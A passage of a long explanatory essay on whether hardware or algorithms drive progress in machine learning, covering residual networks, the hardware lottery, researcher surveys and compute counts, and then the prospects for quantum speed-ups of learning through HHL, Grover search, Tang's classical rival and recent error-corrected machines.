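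*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison on simplified networks, with ten random starts for each design. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times worse in plain networks and 1.5 times worse in networks with shortcuts, so the shortcuts reduced the problem without removing it. The deepest plain network would train only with steps a tenth as large as the others used, which may account for part of the gap after a fixed number of passes.

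Researchers still give different explanations for why deep plain networks fail. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) attributes the failure to error signals that vanish or explode. He and colleagues had thought vanishing signals unlikely, because their networks rescaled the signals at every layer and the error signals they measured were of a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly. If that is right, enough computation would eventually have worked, though even a machine a thousand times faster might have fallen far short.

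### How far the experiment supports the view

These results show that an unchanged algorithm can waste additional computation, but not that it always does. In their earlier paper, He and colleagues had also widened a 22-layer network by putting more neurons in each layer, which multiplied the computation per image by 2.3. Its top-5 error (how often the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses) fell from 6.27 to 5.71 percent. A team with a faster computer and no new algorithm could have gained some accuracy by building wider networks.

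A team without shortcut connections would have gained less than a team with them. The 152-layer network, which used shortcuts, had a top-5 error of 4.49 percent and needed about a fifth of the wide network's computation per image. The two designs also differed in other ways, so the improvement cannot be attributed to shortcuts alone.

The shortcut was a small invention, but it mattered because it changed the arrangement of layers, and without it the extra layers did harm. Defenders of hardware can point out that the training rule was still backpropagation and that programmers could add shortcuts with standard software. Kosko would presumably have called the shortcut a clever tweak to an old algorithm.

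The timing also supports the hardware side. Nobody could discover that a 34-layer network learns worse than an 18-layer one before computers could train both on a million photographs. The large networks in the February paper took three to four weeks to train on four or eight GPUs. The team had started training even deeper networks, which did worse, but stopped after 20 passes through the data for lack of time, so they could not be sure the extra depth would hurt the final results. The researcher in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* made a similar point about backpropagation, which people understood decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful. On this reading, algorithms were missing in 2015 mainly because the hardware that exposed the need for them was new. That is a reason to expect researchers to close the gaps quickly, but they would still need new algorithms to do it.

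### Limits that did not last

Some of the limits these writers described have since disappeared. In February 2015 making networks extremely deep did not help on ImageNet, but by December it did. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* describes residual networks as a standard building block that researchers use to train hundreds of layers by ordinary methods.

Allen and Greaves's forecast for 2045 cannot be judged yet, but they put too much weight on brain science. They wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would "absolutely require" much faster progress in understanding every facet of the brain. Neural networks have improved enormously since 2011 without that progress, through researchers building systems from scratch. Jordan pointed out in 2014 that the brain almost certainly does not use backpropagation, and that adopting it was a step away from imitating the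 brain.

Jordan's own examples of what machines could not do are also out of date. He told Gomes that they were far from handling cluttered scenes, the relations between many objects, or questions such as what would happen if someone sat on something in the picture. He also said that Google's search engine handled the word "not" badly, as in a search for a city not near a river. The leading chatbots of 2026 can usually answer such questions and discuss a photograph full of objects, though they still make mistakes. Their progress does not refute Jordan's argument, because he was describing the machines of his day and expected slow improvement. The chatbots run on far more computation than anyone used in 2014, and most of them are transformers, which have shortcut connections around their layers.

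## The view that hardware matters through the algorithms it makes possible

Because Kaiming He and his colleagues had enough GPUs to train very deep networks, they discovered that such networks learn badly. They then invented a remedy. On the third view, most progress happens this way. Cheap computation lets researchers find better algorithms and use old ones that were once impractical. If so, a new kind of machine would help mainly indirectly, and the gains would take time.

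In 2013, Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec in 1998, described the puzzle behind this view. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and almost nothing else in wide use had improved so fast. Yet algorithms in many fields seemed to have improved at a similar rate, which he estimated was well within a factor of two. He found this odd because a few huge companies coordinate closely to make chips, while many people work separately to invent algorithms for their own problems.

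His figures came from Katja Grace's then-unpublished study of several computing domains, which Brundage also used. Over 25 years, better hardware had cut the time needed to solve one common type of large equation system by a factor of 10,000, and better algorithms had cut it by a factor of a million. Over 30 years, simulations of many bodies attracting one another had gained a factor of 10 million from hardware and 10 billion from algorithms. In both cases, algorithms had contributed about one and a half times as many doublings as hardware. In chess and Go programs, hardware and algorithms each accounted for roughly half of the progress. The similarity between hardware and algorithm gains is partly a matter of selection, because Grace's physics examples were already known for large software gains.

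### Why the two might improve together

Algorithmic progress may have little to do with hardware. The good ideas behind it might have worked just as well on older computers, and hardware and algorithms may have improved at similar rates by chance or because both are digital and therefore easy to reason about formally. Hanson considered the digital explanation but noted that many other digital technologies had not improved nearly as fast.

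People may also already know a better algorithm that is not worth using until computers are faster. Suppose an old method needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 1,000n. A computer that can manage 10,000 steps in the time available solves problems of size 100 with the old method but only size 10 with the new one, so nobody uses the new one. On a computer 10,000 times faster, the old method reaches size 10,000 and the new one size 100,000. Programmers switch, and a historian of algorithms records a tenfold improvement in the size of problem they can solve, although the new method was already known and became useful only because the hardware was faster.

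Hanson leaned towards a third explanation, that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but testing them takes computation. The report *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same point about AI, as Brundage did in his list of links between hardware and software. With IDSIA's fortyfold speed-up from a graphics card, a team could try about forty designs in the time one would have taken before.

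Some algorithmic progress is adaptation to new machines. For example, programmers had to rewrite existing methods to run on parallel chips. The rewritten methods count as better software, but they would have had little value without the new chips.

These explanations predict different things if hardware stops improving. Progress from independent insights would continue at the same pace. Progress that depends on experiments would slow down, and so would progress from adapting algorithms to chips, once programmers had made good use of the existing ones. Hanson proposed a similar test. By 2013, single processors had nearly stopped getting faster, while parallel hardware was still improving. If hardware was driving algorithms, parallel algorithms should keep improving as before and serial ones should slow down. He added that, in that case, governments would do better to subsidise research on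 hardware than on algorithms.

### Ideas that suit the chips

Faster hardware helps some ideas more than others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argued that unsuitable hardware can make a good idea look like a failure.

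Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer he designed in the 1830s but never completed, partly because nobody could make its parts precisely enough. A more recent example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but most of the field didn't adopt them until about three decades later. She blames much of the delay on ordinary processors, which were poorly suited to doing thousands of multiplications at once. She compares a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, with a paper a year later that did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

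Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which are well suited to logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, which gave researchers another reason to work on logical rules instead.

Her example from the GPU era is capsule networks, which a team at Google Brain introduced in 2017. A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector, whereas an ordinary neuron outputs a single number. According to *NASCaps* (2020), the vector's length gives the probability that an object is present, and its entries describe properties such as the object's position, rotation and width. Each capsule makes predictions, called votes, for the capsules in the next layer, and a routing procedure gives more weight to votes that agree. Capsule networks were designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together,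 which convolutional networks do poorly.

Routing and voting are hard to express as the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. According to Hooker, capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and similar chips. Researchers later devised routing procedures that need less computation, but the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) reports that voting was also slow, which it attributes to software tuned for the few operations that popular networks use. *NASCaps* adds that existing neural-network chips didn't support the capsule operations, and describes CapsAcc, a separate hardware design for them.

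This explains why few people experimented with capsule networks, but nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten convolutional ones on better-suited chips. Ordinary neural networks are better evidence for Hooker's argument, because they did beat competing methods once the hardware changed.

Her argument implies that quantum, optical and brain-inspired machines would start at a disadvantage. The leading algorithms of 2015 had become dominant partly because they suited GPUs. An unfamiliar device would therefore start with few algorithms that suited it, and people would judge it by how well it ran algorithms chosen for GPUs. If such a device had no learning algorithms, it could be unsuited to learning, or it could just be that hardly anyone had had one to experiment on.

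Hardware also takes years to adapt. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, while hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. She lists optical, quantum and brain-inspired computing among the risky directions that need long-term funding. Specialised chips make the problem worse because the better they run today's networks, the more a researcher gives up by trying something else.

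### What researchers believe

AI Impacts and its collaborators have asked machine learning researchers how much hardware mattered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes their first survey, from May and June 2016. They invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. Each received three questions about the causes of progress, chosen at random from a set of five.

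In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 over the past ten years, and asked them to imagine that it had fallen by a factor of only 5, or about half as many halvings of the price. Respondents then estimated what percentage smaller the advance in AI would have been. For the other questions, they imagined half as much researcher effort, half as much effort on enlarging training datasets and making them available, half as much funding, or half as much progress in algorithms. AI Impacts repeated the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which received 738 responses, from 17 percent of those invited.

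| Imagined change over the decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 (%) | Number who answered, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost falls by a factor of 5, not 20 | 50 | 64 | 60 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50 | 59 | 50 |
| Half the effort on training data | 40 | 71 | 50 |
| Half the funding | 40 | 68 | 35 |
| Half the researcher effort | 30 | 71 | 25 |

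Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked again in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey as a whole received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of those invited. The hardware change again had the largest estimated effect, while researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest. The differences were modest, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

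The hardware question is not quite comparable with the others. If hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, a dollar at the end of the decade would have bought a quarter as much, whereas the question about researchers involved only halving their number. The 2016 wording may also have influenced the answers, since it offered 75 percent as a possible answer for hardware and 50 percent for researchers. In 2023, so many respondents answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the questions.

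The median estimates of how much progress would be lost by halving each input in turn add up to 210 percent in 2016 and 220 percent in 2022. If each input supplied its own separate share of progress, the losses would add up to about 50 percent. Funding overlaps with the other inputs because it pays for them, but even without it the totals are 170 and 185 percent. The sums are rough because different people answered different questions, but they suggest that researchers think the inputs depend on one another, so that losing much of one makes the others less useful. The third view makes the same claim, though the survey is only evidence of opinion. The survey also had no question about whether cheaper hardware had helped by enlarging networks or by allowing more experiments.

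### How much computation an invention takes

If better algorithms come from experiments, it should be possible to count how much computation those experiments used. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, did this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) for two large language models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations used to train them. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and worked out how many operations per second the team's hardware could perform.

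The totals vary widely. The 2015 paper on byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces, used about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A 2024 paper on training a model to predict several pieces of text at once used about 4 × 10²³, more than 40,000 times as much. Excluding nine innovations that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76).

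Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. He concluded that limits on computation alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This suggests that many useful ideas need only modest hardware by 2025 standards, which seems to count against the third view. The experiments that produced the transformer ran on a single machine with eight GPUs and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But hardware that was modest in 2017 would have been extraordinary earlier. The same experiments would have taken about 2,500 years at 500 million operations a second, roughly the speed Moravec gave for the computers that ran AI programs in 1998.

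The list also shows that much algorithmic progress consists of adapting to existing hardware. Thirteen of the 36 innovations do mathematically the same calculation as before, only more efficiently. Several of these divide the work of training among thousands of GPUs. FlashAttention, from 2022, rearranges part of the transformer's calculation so that a GPU spends less time moving data in and out of memory. Programmers of an optical or quantum machine could not simply reuse such improvements and would have to invent their own.

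Improvements of this kind often need a lot of hardware but little total computation, because researchers have to test them at full scale but need only a few steps to check that the answers match. Five of the nine innovations that used almost no FLOP were developed on more hardware than eight H100s.

The counts cover only published experiments that worked, so the true totals, including failures and early trials, must be higher. But researchers who had less computation would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett could not include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he had no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, 12 of which came from industry. He also counted every innovation equally, including those that mattered far less than the transformer.

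### Does hardware drive algorithms?

Two trends can rise together without either causing the other. Money is an obvious common cause, since a company that expects AI to be profitable buys more chips and hires more researchers. Barnett's own figures support this explanation. The hardware used to develop each innovation grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew by only about 1.3, so bigger budgets must account for much of the rise. A researcher who has a thousand GPUs may also run a large experiment simply because the GPUs are available.

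Algorithms can also influence hardware, as when companies designed chips for neural networks after the networks had started to outperform other methods. Part of the link between hardware and algorithmic progress also comes from how people measure algorithms. In the earlier example, the new method needs ten times fewer steps than the old one at size 10,000, but a hundred times fewer at size 100,000. If researchers measure progress on the largest problems their computers can handle, a faster computer increases the new algorithm's measured advantage even if nobody has improved the algorithm.

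The best reply is the history of the GPU. Companies developed GPUs for video games, so neither the needs nor the budgets of AI researchers can explain why GPUs existed. Better networks followed, so hardware clearly came first in this case. This is only one case, but it is the most important one for machine learning.

Events since 2013 also fit Hanson's prediction about parallel algorithms. The transformer replaced networks that read text one word at a time, partly because GPUs can process all the words of a training text at once. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since researchers with parallel machines will naturally work on parallel algorithms, and progress on serial ones may have slowed because researchers stopped working on them.

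The GPU was also cheap. Millions of people had bought one to play games, so a graduate student with an unusual idea could test it at home. Moravec had doubted that ten researchers with supercomputers could get through enough trial and error, and the same doubt applies to a quantum computer that only a few laboratories own. If the third view is right, the number of people who can experiment on a new machine may matter as much as its speed.

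## Whether gate-based quantum computers can speed up machine learning

A gate-based quantum computer would run an ordinary neural network very slowly. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compared a chip like Nvidia's A100 graphics processor with a hypothetical quantum computer, which they generously assumed had 10,000 error-corrected qubits that could all operate at once. They estimated that the graphics processor could do 195 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, and the quantum computer about 10,500. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million such steps, which would take the quantum computer about a minute and a half and the graphics processor about five billionths of a second.

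A quantum computer can therefore help only where a special algorithm reaches the answer in far fewer steps. By 2015 researchers had proposed many such algorithms for machine learning. Many built on a 2008 method for solving linear equations, and others on a quantum search method.

### Qubits and amplitudes

Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1. Before measurement, its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for each result, and the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude. Two qubits together have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so 30 qubits have about a billion, and a single operation can change all of them.

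Measuring the 30 qubits, however, yields only 30 ones and zeros and destroys the amplitudes, so the user never sees the billion numbers. The amplitudes are useful because they can be negative, which allows wrong answers to cancel in the way Moravec described. Researchers have found sequences of operations that produce this cancellation only for certain problems.

### The linear-systems algorithm

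*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) presents HHL, an algorithm that uses amplitudes to hold long lists of numbers. HHL works on systems of the form Ax = b, where A is a table with n rows and n columns, b is a known list of n numbers and x is the unknown list. A linear model predicts with a single weighted sum, and the weights that minimize its squared error on the training data satisfy such a system, with one unknown for each weight. The weights of a deep network can't be found this way, because the fixed functions between the layers make the output depend on the weights in a more complicated way. HHL is therefore a candidate for speeding up older and simpler methods, not backpropagation.

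The algorithm relies on the fact that a symmetric table A has n special lists, its eigenvectors. Multiplying one of them by A only rescales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Any b is a mixture of eigenvectors, and dividing each one's share of b by its eigenvalue gives x. HHL does this division in six steps:

1. The computer prepares log₂ n qubits whose amplitudes are the entries of b, scaled so that their squares add up to one.
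2. It applies an operation built from A, written e^(iAt), for many different times t at once. Amplitudes in general have an angle as well as a size, like the hand of a clock, and this operation turns the angle of each eigenvector's share at a speed set by its eigenvalue.
3. A Fourier transform, which picks out the frequencies in a signal, converts those speeds into estimates of the eigenvalues and writes them into extra qubits.
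4. The computer rotates one more qubit so that its amplitude for the result 1 is C/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue and C is a constant no larger than the smallest eigenvalue.
5. It runs steps 2 and 3 backwards to erase the estimates.
6. It measures the qubit from step 4. If the result is 1, the original qubits now have amplitudes proportional to the entries of x. If it is 0, the run has failed and the computer starts again.

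Suppose a system has two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and their shares of b are 0.6 and 0.8. The correct shares of x are then 0.6 and 1.6. With C at 0.5, the amplitudes for the result 1 are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which are in the same proportion as the correct shares. The chance of that result is 0.09 + 0.64, or 73 percent.

If the eigenvalues lie further apart, C has to be smaller and more runs fail. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is the condition number, κ. In the worst case a run succeeds with a probability of about 1/κ², which means about κ² repetitions, but a standard quantum technique reduces this to about κ.

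Harrow and colleagues gave the running time as roughly log(n)·s²κ²/ε, where s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of A and ε is the acceptable error. Doubling the number of equations adds one qubit and hardly any running time. A classical computer needs at least n steps just to write down the answer.

### Aaronson's four conditions

Scott Aaronson's 2015 essay *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* lists four conditions that a problem must meet for HHL to reach this speed.

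The quantum computer has to load b quickly, because reading n numbers one after another takes n steps, which removes its speed advantage. Quantum random-access memory (QRAM) is the proposed solution, and it would let the computer look up all the stored values at once. But the entries of b must also be of roughly similar size, or the memory must store data for locating the large ones, such as running totals of the entries' squares. Aaronson added that a QRAM with a separate processor for every stored number would not give a quantum computer this advantage, because a classical machine with that many processors could solve the system in about (log n)² steps.

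The quantum computer also has to apply the operation built from A quickly. Researchers know how to do this for some special tables, including those with only a few non-zero entries in each row, provided a QRAM supplies the positions and values of those entries. Tables of word counts in documents come fairly close to having so few non-zero entries, since most documents contain few of the words in a dictionary, but tables of brightness values in photographs do not.

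The table must be well conditioned, meaning that κ is small. If κ grows as a power of n, so does the running time.

Finally, the user must need only a summary of the answer. Measuring the quantum state that HHL produces reveals only limited statistics about x, such as where any extremely large entries are. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives a simple example in which every entry of x is 1 or −1, and the state is enough to estimate what fraction are −1. To learn one particular entry, the user generally has to repeat the algorithm about n times. For a linear model, the state could supply a prediction for one new example, because a prediction is a weighted sum over all the entries. Copying the trained model onto an ordinary computer would require the individual entries.

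Aaronson knew of one fully worked-out application, which concerned how objects scatter radar-like waves. It avoided QRAM because a formula generates the entries of A and b. *Concrete resource analysis of the quantum linear system algorithm* (2015) counted the operations for a two-dimensional version. A rough comparison of formulas had suggested that HHL would overtake classical methods at about 332 million unknowns. The paper's detailed count at that size produced "impressively large numbers" because it included constants that the formulas leave out.

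Meeting the conditions also makes the problem easier for classical computers. Aaronson illustrated this with a 2013 quantum algorithm for deciding which of two groups of examples a new example resembles more. For groups of m examples with n numbers each, it takes about log(mn)/ε steps, where ε is the allowed error. If the numbers are uniform enough to load quickly, a classical program can estimate the same quantity from random samples in about log(mn)/ε² steps. At an error of 1 percent, the classical program needs a hundred times as many steps, which is far less than an exponential difference.

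Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be written as a linear system, so if quantum computers have an exponential advantage on any problem, HHL must have one on some linear systems. But the systems in this proof are highly artificial, and Aaronson thought the speed-up on them should be credited to the algorithm that was translated into a linear system.

### The advantage in numbers

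Aaronson gave HHL's running time as roughly log(n)·κ·s/ε, which is better than the original formula, where κ and s are squared. *Quantum linear systems algorithms* (Dervovic, Herbster and colleagues, 2018) explains several of the improvements made after 2008. If a system has n = 2³⁰ unknowns (about a billion), s = 10 non-zero entries in each row, a condition number κ of 1,000 and an acceptable error ε of 0.01, the quantum computer needs about 30 × 1,000 × 10 × 100 steps, or 3 × 10⁷.

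A common classical choice is the conjugate gradient method, which starts with a guess and improves it by repeatedly multiplying by A. It takes about n·s·√κ·ln(1/ε) steps, which here is about 1.6 × 10¹², or about 50,000 times as many as HHL. Both formulas leave out constant factors, and the classical one assumes that A is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive. Otherwise, √κ becomes κ and the count rises to about 5 × 10¹³.

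Under the original 2008 formula, HHL takes 3 × 10¹¹ steps to solve the same system, only about a fifth of the classical count. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) later replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε). This speeds up preparing the quantum state, but a user who wants a precise number from the state still has to prepare and measure it many times.

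Quantum steps are also slower. Suppose a classical chip performs 10¹³ steps a second and a quantum computer performs 10⁴. These round figures are somewhat more favorable to the quantum computer than those of Hoefler and colleagues.

| Task | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| HHL, one run | 3 × 10⁷ | 50 minutes |
| Conjugate gradient, all entries of x | 1.6 × 10¹² | 0.16 seconds |
| HHL, repeated to read all entries of x | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 100,000 years |

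A real chip would take longer than 0.16 seconds because it would spend most of its time fetching the table from memory. Fetching it takes about 2.5 seconds at the 10,000 gigabits a second that Hoefler and colleagues assume.

The quantum computer would be faster on a large enough system, because the classical time grows with n and the quantum time only with log n. With the other numbers unchanged, both computers would take about 75 minutes to solve a system with about 3 × 10¹³ unknowns. An exponential speed-up can therefore make up for very slow steps, if a QRAM exists. Without one, the quantum computer would have to read the whole table again each time it applied A. Even for the billion-unknown system, one reading takes about three minutes at the one gigabit a second that Hoefler and colleagues allow, and HHL applies A on the order of 100,000 times, so the readings would take more than six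 months. Most machine learning involves a lot of data as well as a lot of computation, and Hoefler and colleagues concluded that quantum computers suit problems with a lot of computation but little data.

### Quadratic speed-ups and the break-even size

Many other proposals rely on Grover's search algorithm. Suppose exactly one of N settings is right, and the only way to find it is to test them. A classical computer may need up to N tests. Grover's algorithm starts with an equal amplitude of 1/√N on every setting. Each step flips the sign of the right setting's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which raises the right setting's amplitude by about 2/√N. After roughly 0.8√N steps, a measurement will almost certainly find the right setting. For a million settings, this takes about 800 steps.

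This reduction from N steps to about √N is a quadratic speed-up. At the rates above, and leaving out the factor of 0.8, the classical search takes N/10¹³ seconds and the quantum search takes √N/10⁴ seconds. These times are equal when √N is 10⁹, so the break-even size is 10¹⁸, and the classical chip finishes first on anything smaller. At the break-even size, both searches take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

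Classical users can also add chips. A hundred chips search a hundred times as fast as one, which raises the break-even size to 10²² and the break-even time to nearly four months. Adding quantum computers helps less, because a hundred of them sharing a search are only ten times as fast as one.

The calculation so far assumes that a test is a single operation. Hoefler and colleagues let each test take M operations on both computers, which multiplies the break-even time by M. They compared their quantum computer with a specialised classical chip that performs 550 trillion 16-bit operations a second. They regarded runs longer than about two weeks as impractical. Within that limit, a quadratic speed-up allows only 0.2 operations per test, so even a single-operation test would take too long to break even. A cubic speed-up (from N³ steps to N) allows 45,800 operations, and a quartic one (from N⁴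 to N) allows 2.8 million. They concluded that quadratic speed-ups are not enough, and listed many current approaches to training among the likely dead ends.

The break-even time is even longer for neural networks. Running one layer with a million weights takes about two million operations, so at the round rates a quantum search over possible weights would need some 6,000 years to catch up with a classical search. Networks are also trained by backpropagation rather than by testing random weights, so a faster blind search would have to match backpropagation before it could speed up training.

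The conclusion depends on the ratio of quantum to classical computing speed, and future quantum computers might be faster than Hoefler and colleagues assumed. They thought their conclusions would still hold if quantum computers improved by several orders of magnitude, partly because they had compared the quantum computer with only one classical chip and had ignored many of its overheads.

### A forecast from 2014 and the machines of 2026

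In 2014 an online reading group for *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence, discussed whether quantum computers would matter for AI. One participant expected at most quadratic speed-ups on most learning tasks, and expected classical machines to stay ahead for a long time before quantum ones overtook them. The participant thought that in the very long run quantum computers might allow brute-force searches 10 to 20 orders of magnitude larger than classical computers could ever manage.

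Another participant, who had run algorithms on one of D-Wave's quantum annealers, was fairly certain that nothing like a fully entangled 512-qubit computer would exist within 20 years, and guessed it would take more than 50. (Qubits are fully entangled when their joint state can't be described qubit by qubit.) This participant said all progress had stalled. A third participant thought there might be a prototype by 2024 and wider use by 2034.

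Experiments with HHL were tiny at that time. When a reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether anyone had tried the algorithm, Aaronson found a demonstration with two equations in two unknowns, and he thought three were feasible.

A comparison of the forecast with current machines must distinguish physical qubits from logical ones. A physical qubit is a single device, such as an atom or a small superconducting circuit, and it makes frequent errors. A logical, or error-corrected, qubit spreads its information over several physical qubits so that the computer can detect and repair errors.

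Machines with more than 512 physical qubits have existed since 2023, when IBM introduced Condor, a chip with 1,121. Such machines do not by themselves refute the forecast, which runs until 2034, because a machine can have that many qubits without entangling them all in a single state. The belief that progress had stalled was wrong. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes a smaller, 448-atom system that combined the main elements of error correction. The system's lead researcher said a very large computer would need millions of qubits.

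The numbers are smaller for logical qubits. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had run 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits. The task was to produce random samples that classical computers cannot practically reproduce, and it has no use in machine learning. The HHL run in the table above would take about 12,000 times as many operations, even if each step took only one operation.

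The company Quantinuum has reduced errors further on fewer qubits. According to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*, its 98-qubit Helios machine had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, against 772 for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip. Quantinuum (2026) used up to 37 physical qubits for each logical one, so Helios has room for only two logical qubits of that size. The test measured only how well the qubits store information. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) cites about seven errors per 100,000 uses of a simple operation between two logical qubits. At that rate, 30 million operations would produce about 2,000 errors.

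Quantinuum expects to have a fully error-corrected machine by 2029 and projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 very reliable logical ones. At the same ratio, the 10,000 logical qubits that Hoefler and colleagues assumed would need about three million physical ones. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical benefits will take a billion to a trillion operations, whereas recent sampling experiments used a few thousand.

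### The recommendation algorithm and its classical rival

In 2016 the best hope for an exponential speed-up in machine learning was a quantum algorithm by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash for recommending products. Its input is a table of how much each of m users likes each of n products, and it assumes that a small number of user types, k, explains most of the table. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), its running time grows with log(mn) and a power of k, while the running time of the best classical methods then known grew with powers of m and n.

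This quantum recommendation algorithm met all of Aaronson's conditions. It came with a data structure for fast loading, and it had to output only one good recommendation, not the whole table. Ewin Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, but found one that did. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) showed that the data structure that made the quantum algorithm fast would also make a classical one fast.

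The structure is a tree of squared numbers. Suppose a user's ratings of four products are 3, 4, 0 and 12. The bottom level holds their squares (9, 16, 0 and 144), the level above holds the sums of pairs (25 and 144), and the top holds the total (169). A quantum computer can use the tree to prepare a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the ratings. A classical program can use it to pick a product at random, with probability proportional to the square of its rating. The program starts at the top, moves to the right-hand pair with probability 144/169, and continues down in the same way. Each pick takes about as many moves as the tree has levels, which is a small number even for a large table. Measuring the quantum state would pick products with the same probabilities.

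Tang's program uses such random picks throughout. It samples a small number of rows, favouring those with large entries, and works out the main patterns of taste from that sample. It then estimates how strongly the user shares each pattern, again by sampling, and draws a product from the resulting mixture. It never reads a whole row. Its running time also grows only with log(mn) and powers of the other quantities, so the quantum algorithm has no exponential advantage over it.

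The running time of the 2018 version includes very high powers. One factor amounts to k¹², which is a trillion for ten types of user, and another is (1/ε)¹². Tang called direct use infeasible but expected better versions. Both algorithms also assume that the system already knows a constant fraction of everyone's preferences, which real shops do not.

Later researchers lowered the powers. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (October 2026), Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues proved how far they can be lowered for linear systems and several related tasks. They measure a table by a quantity ρ, which equals √r when the table has r equally strong patterns. For well-conditioned systems and a fixed error, the quantum algorithm consults the data about ρ times, while any classical algorithm with Tang's kind of access must in the worst case consult it about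 ρ⁴ times, apart from a logarithmic factor. The group reported that a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, discovered the central result, which they then verified.

A quartic gap is far more useful than a quadratic one. If each look-up took one step, the two machines at the round rates above would break even at a ρ of 1,000 with a quartic gap and a billion with a quadratic one. But a real look-up takes many steps, and the quantum computer still needs a QRAM. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to fill the memory. The proof concerns specially constructed tables, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary data.

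### Savings in memory, and quantum computers as a source of data

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues at Caltech, Google and the company Oratomic proved in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that a small quantum computer can learn from a stream of ordinary data without QRAM. Any classical machine would need exponentially more memory to do the same, however long it ran.

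The method reads each piece of data once and then discards it. In the simplest case, each item has a label of 0 or 1, and the goal is to flip the sign of the amplitude of every item labelled 1. Whenever such an item arrives, the computer rotates its amplitude by a small angle. If each item appears about a thousand times in the data, each rotation is a thousandth of a half turn, so together they flip the sign. The quantum state comes to reflect the whole data set without the computer ever storing the data. HHL-type algorithms can then work on that state, and a further procedure extracts a compact model that an ordinary computer can use for predictions.

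Zhao and colleagues applied this method to fitting a linear classifier and to finding the main pattern in a data set. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could sort film reviews into positive and negative, or analyse gene activity in single cells, with ten thousand to a million times less memory than the classical methods they tested. These figures come from simulations on classical computers and from the method's guaranteed accuracy, because no quantum computer can yet run circuits as long as the method requires.

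However, a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which fit in about 240 megabytes, less memory than a phone has. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with room for all the data takes a comparable number of steps and may well be faster. The advantage would matter for data too large for anyone to store, such as the output of a particle collider. The proof also covers only linear methods, while the leading systems of 2026 are deep networks.

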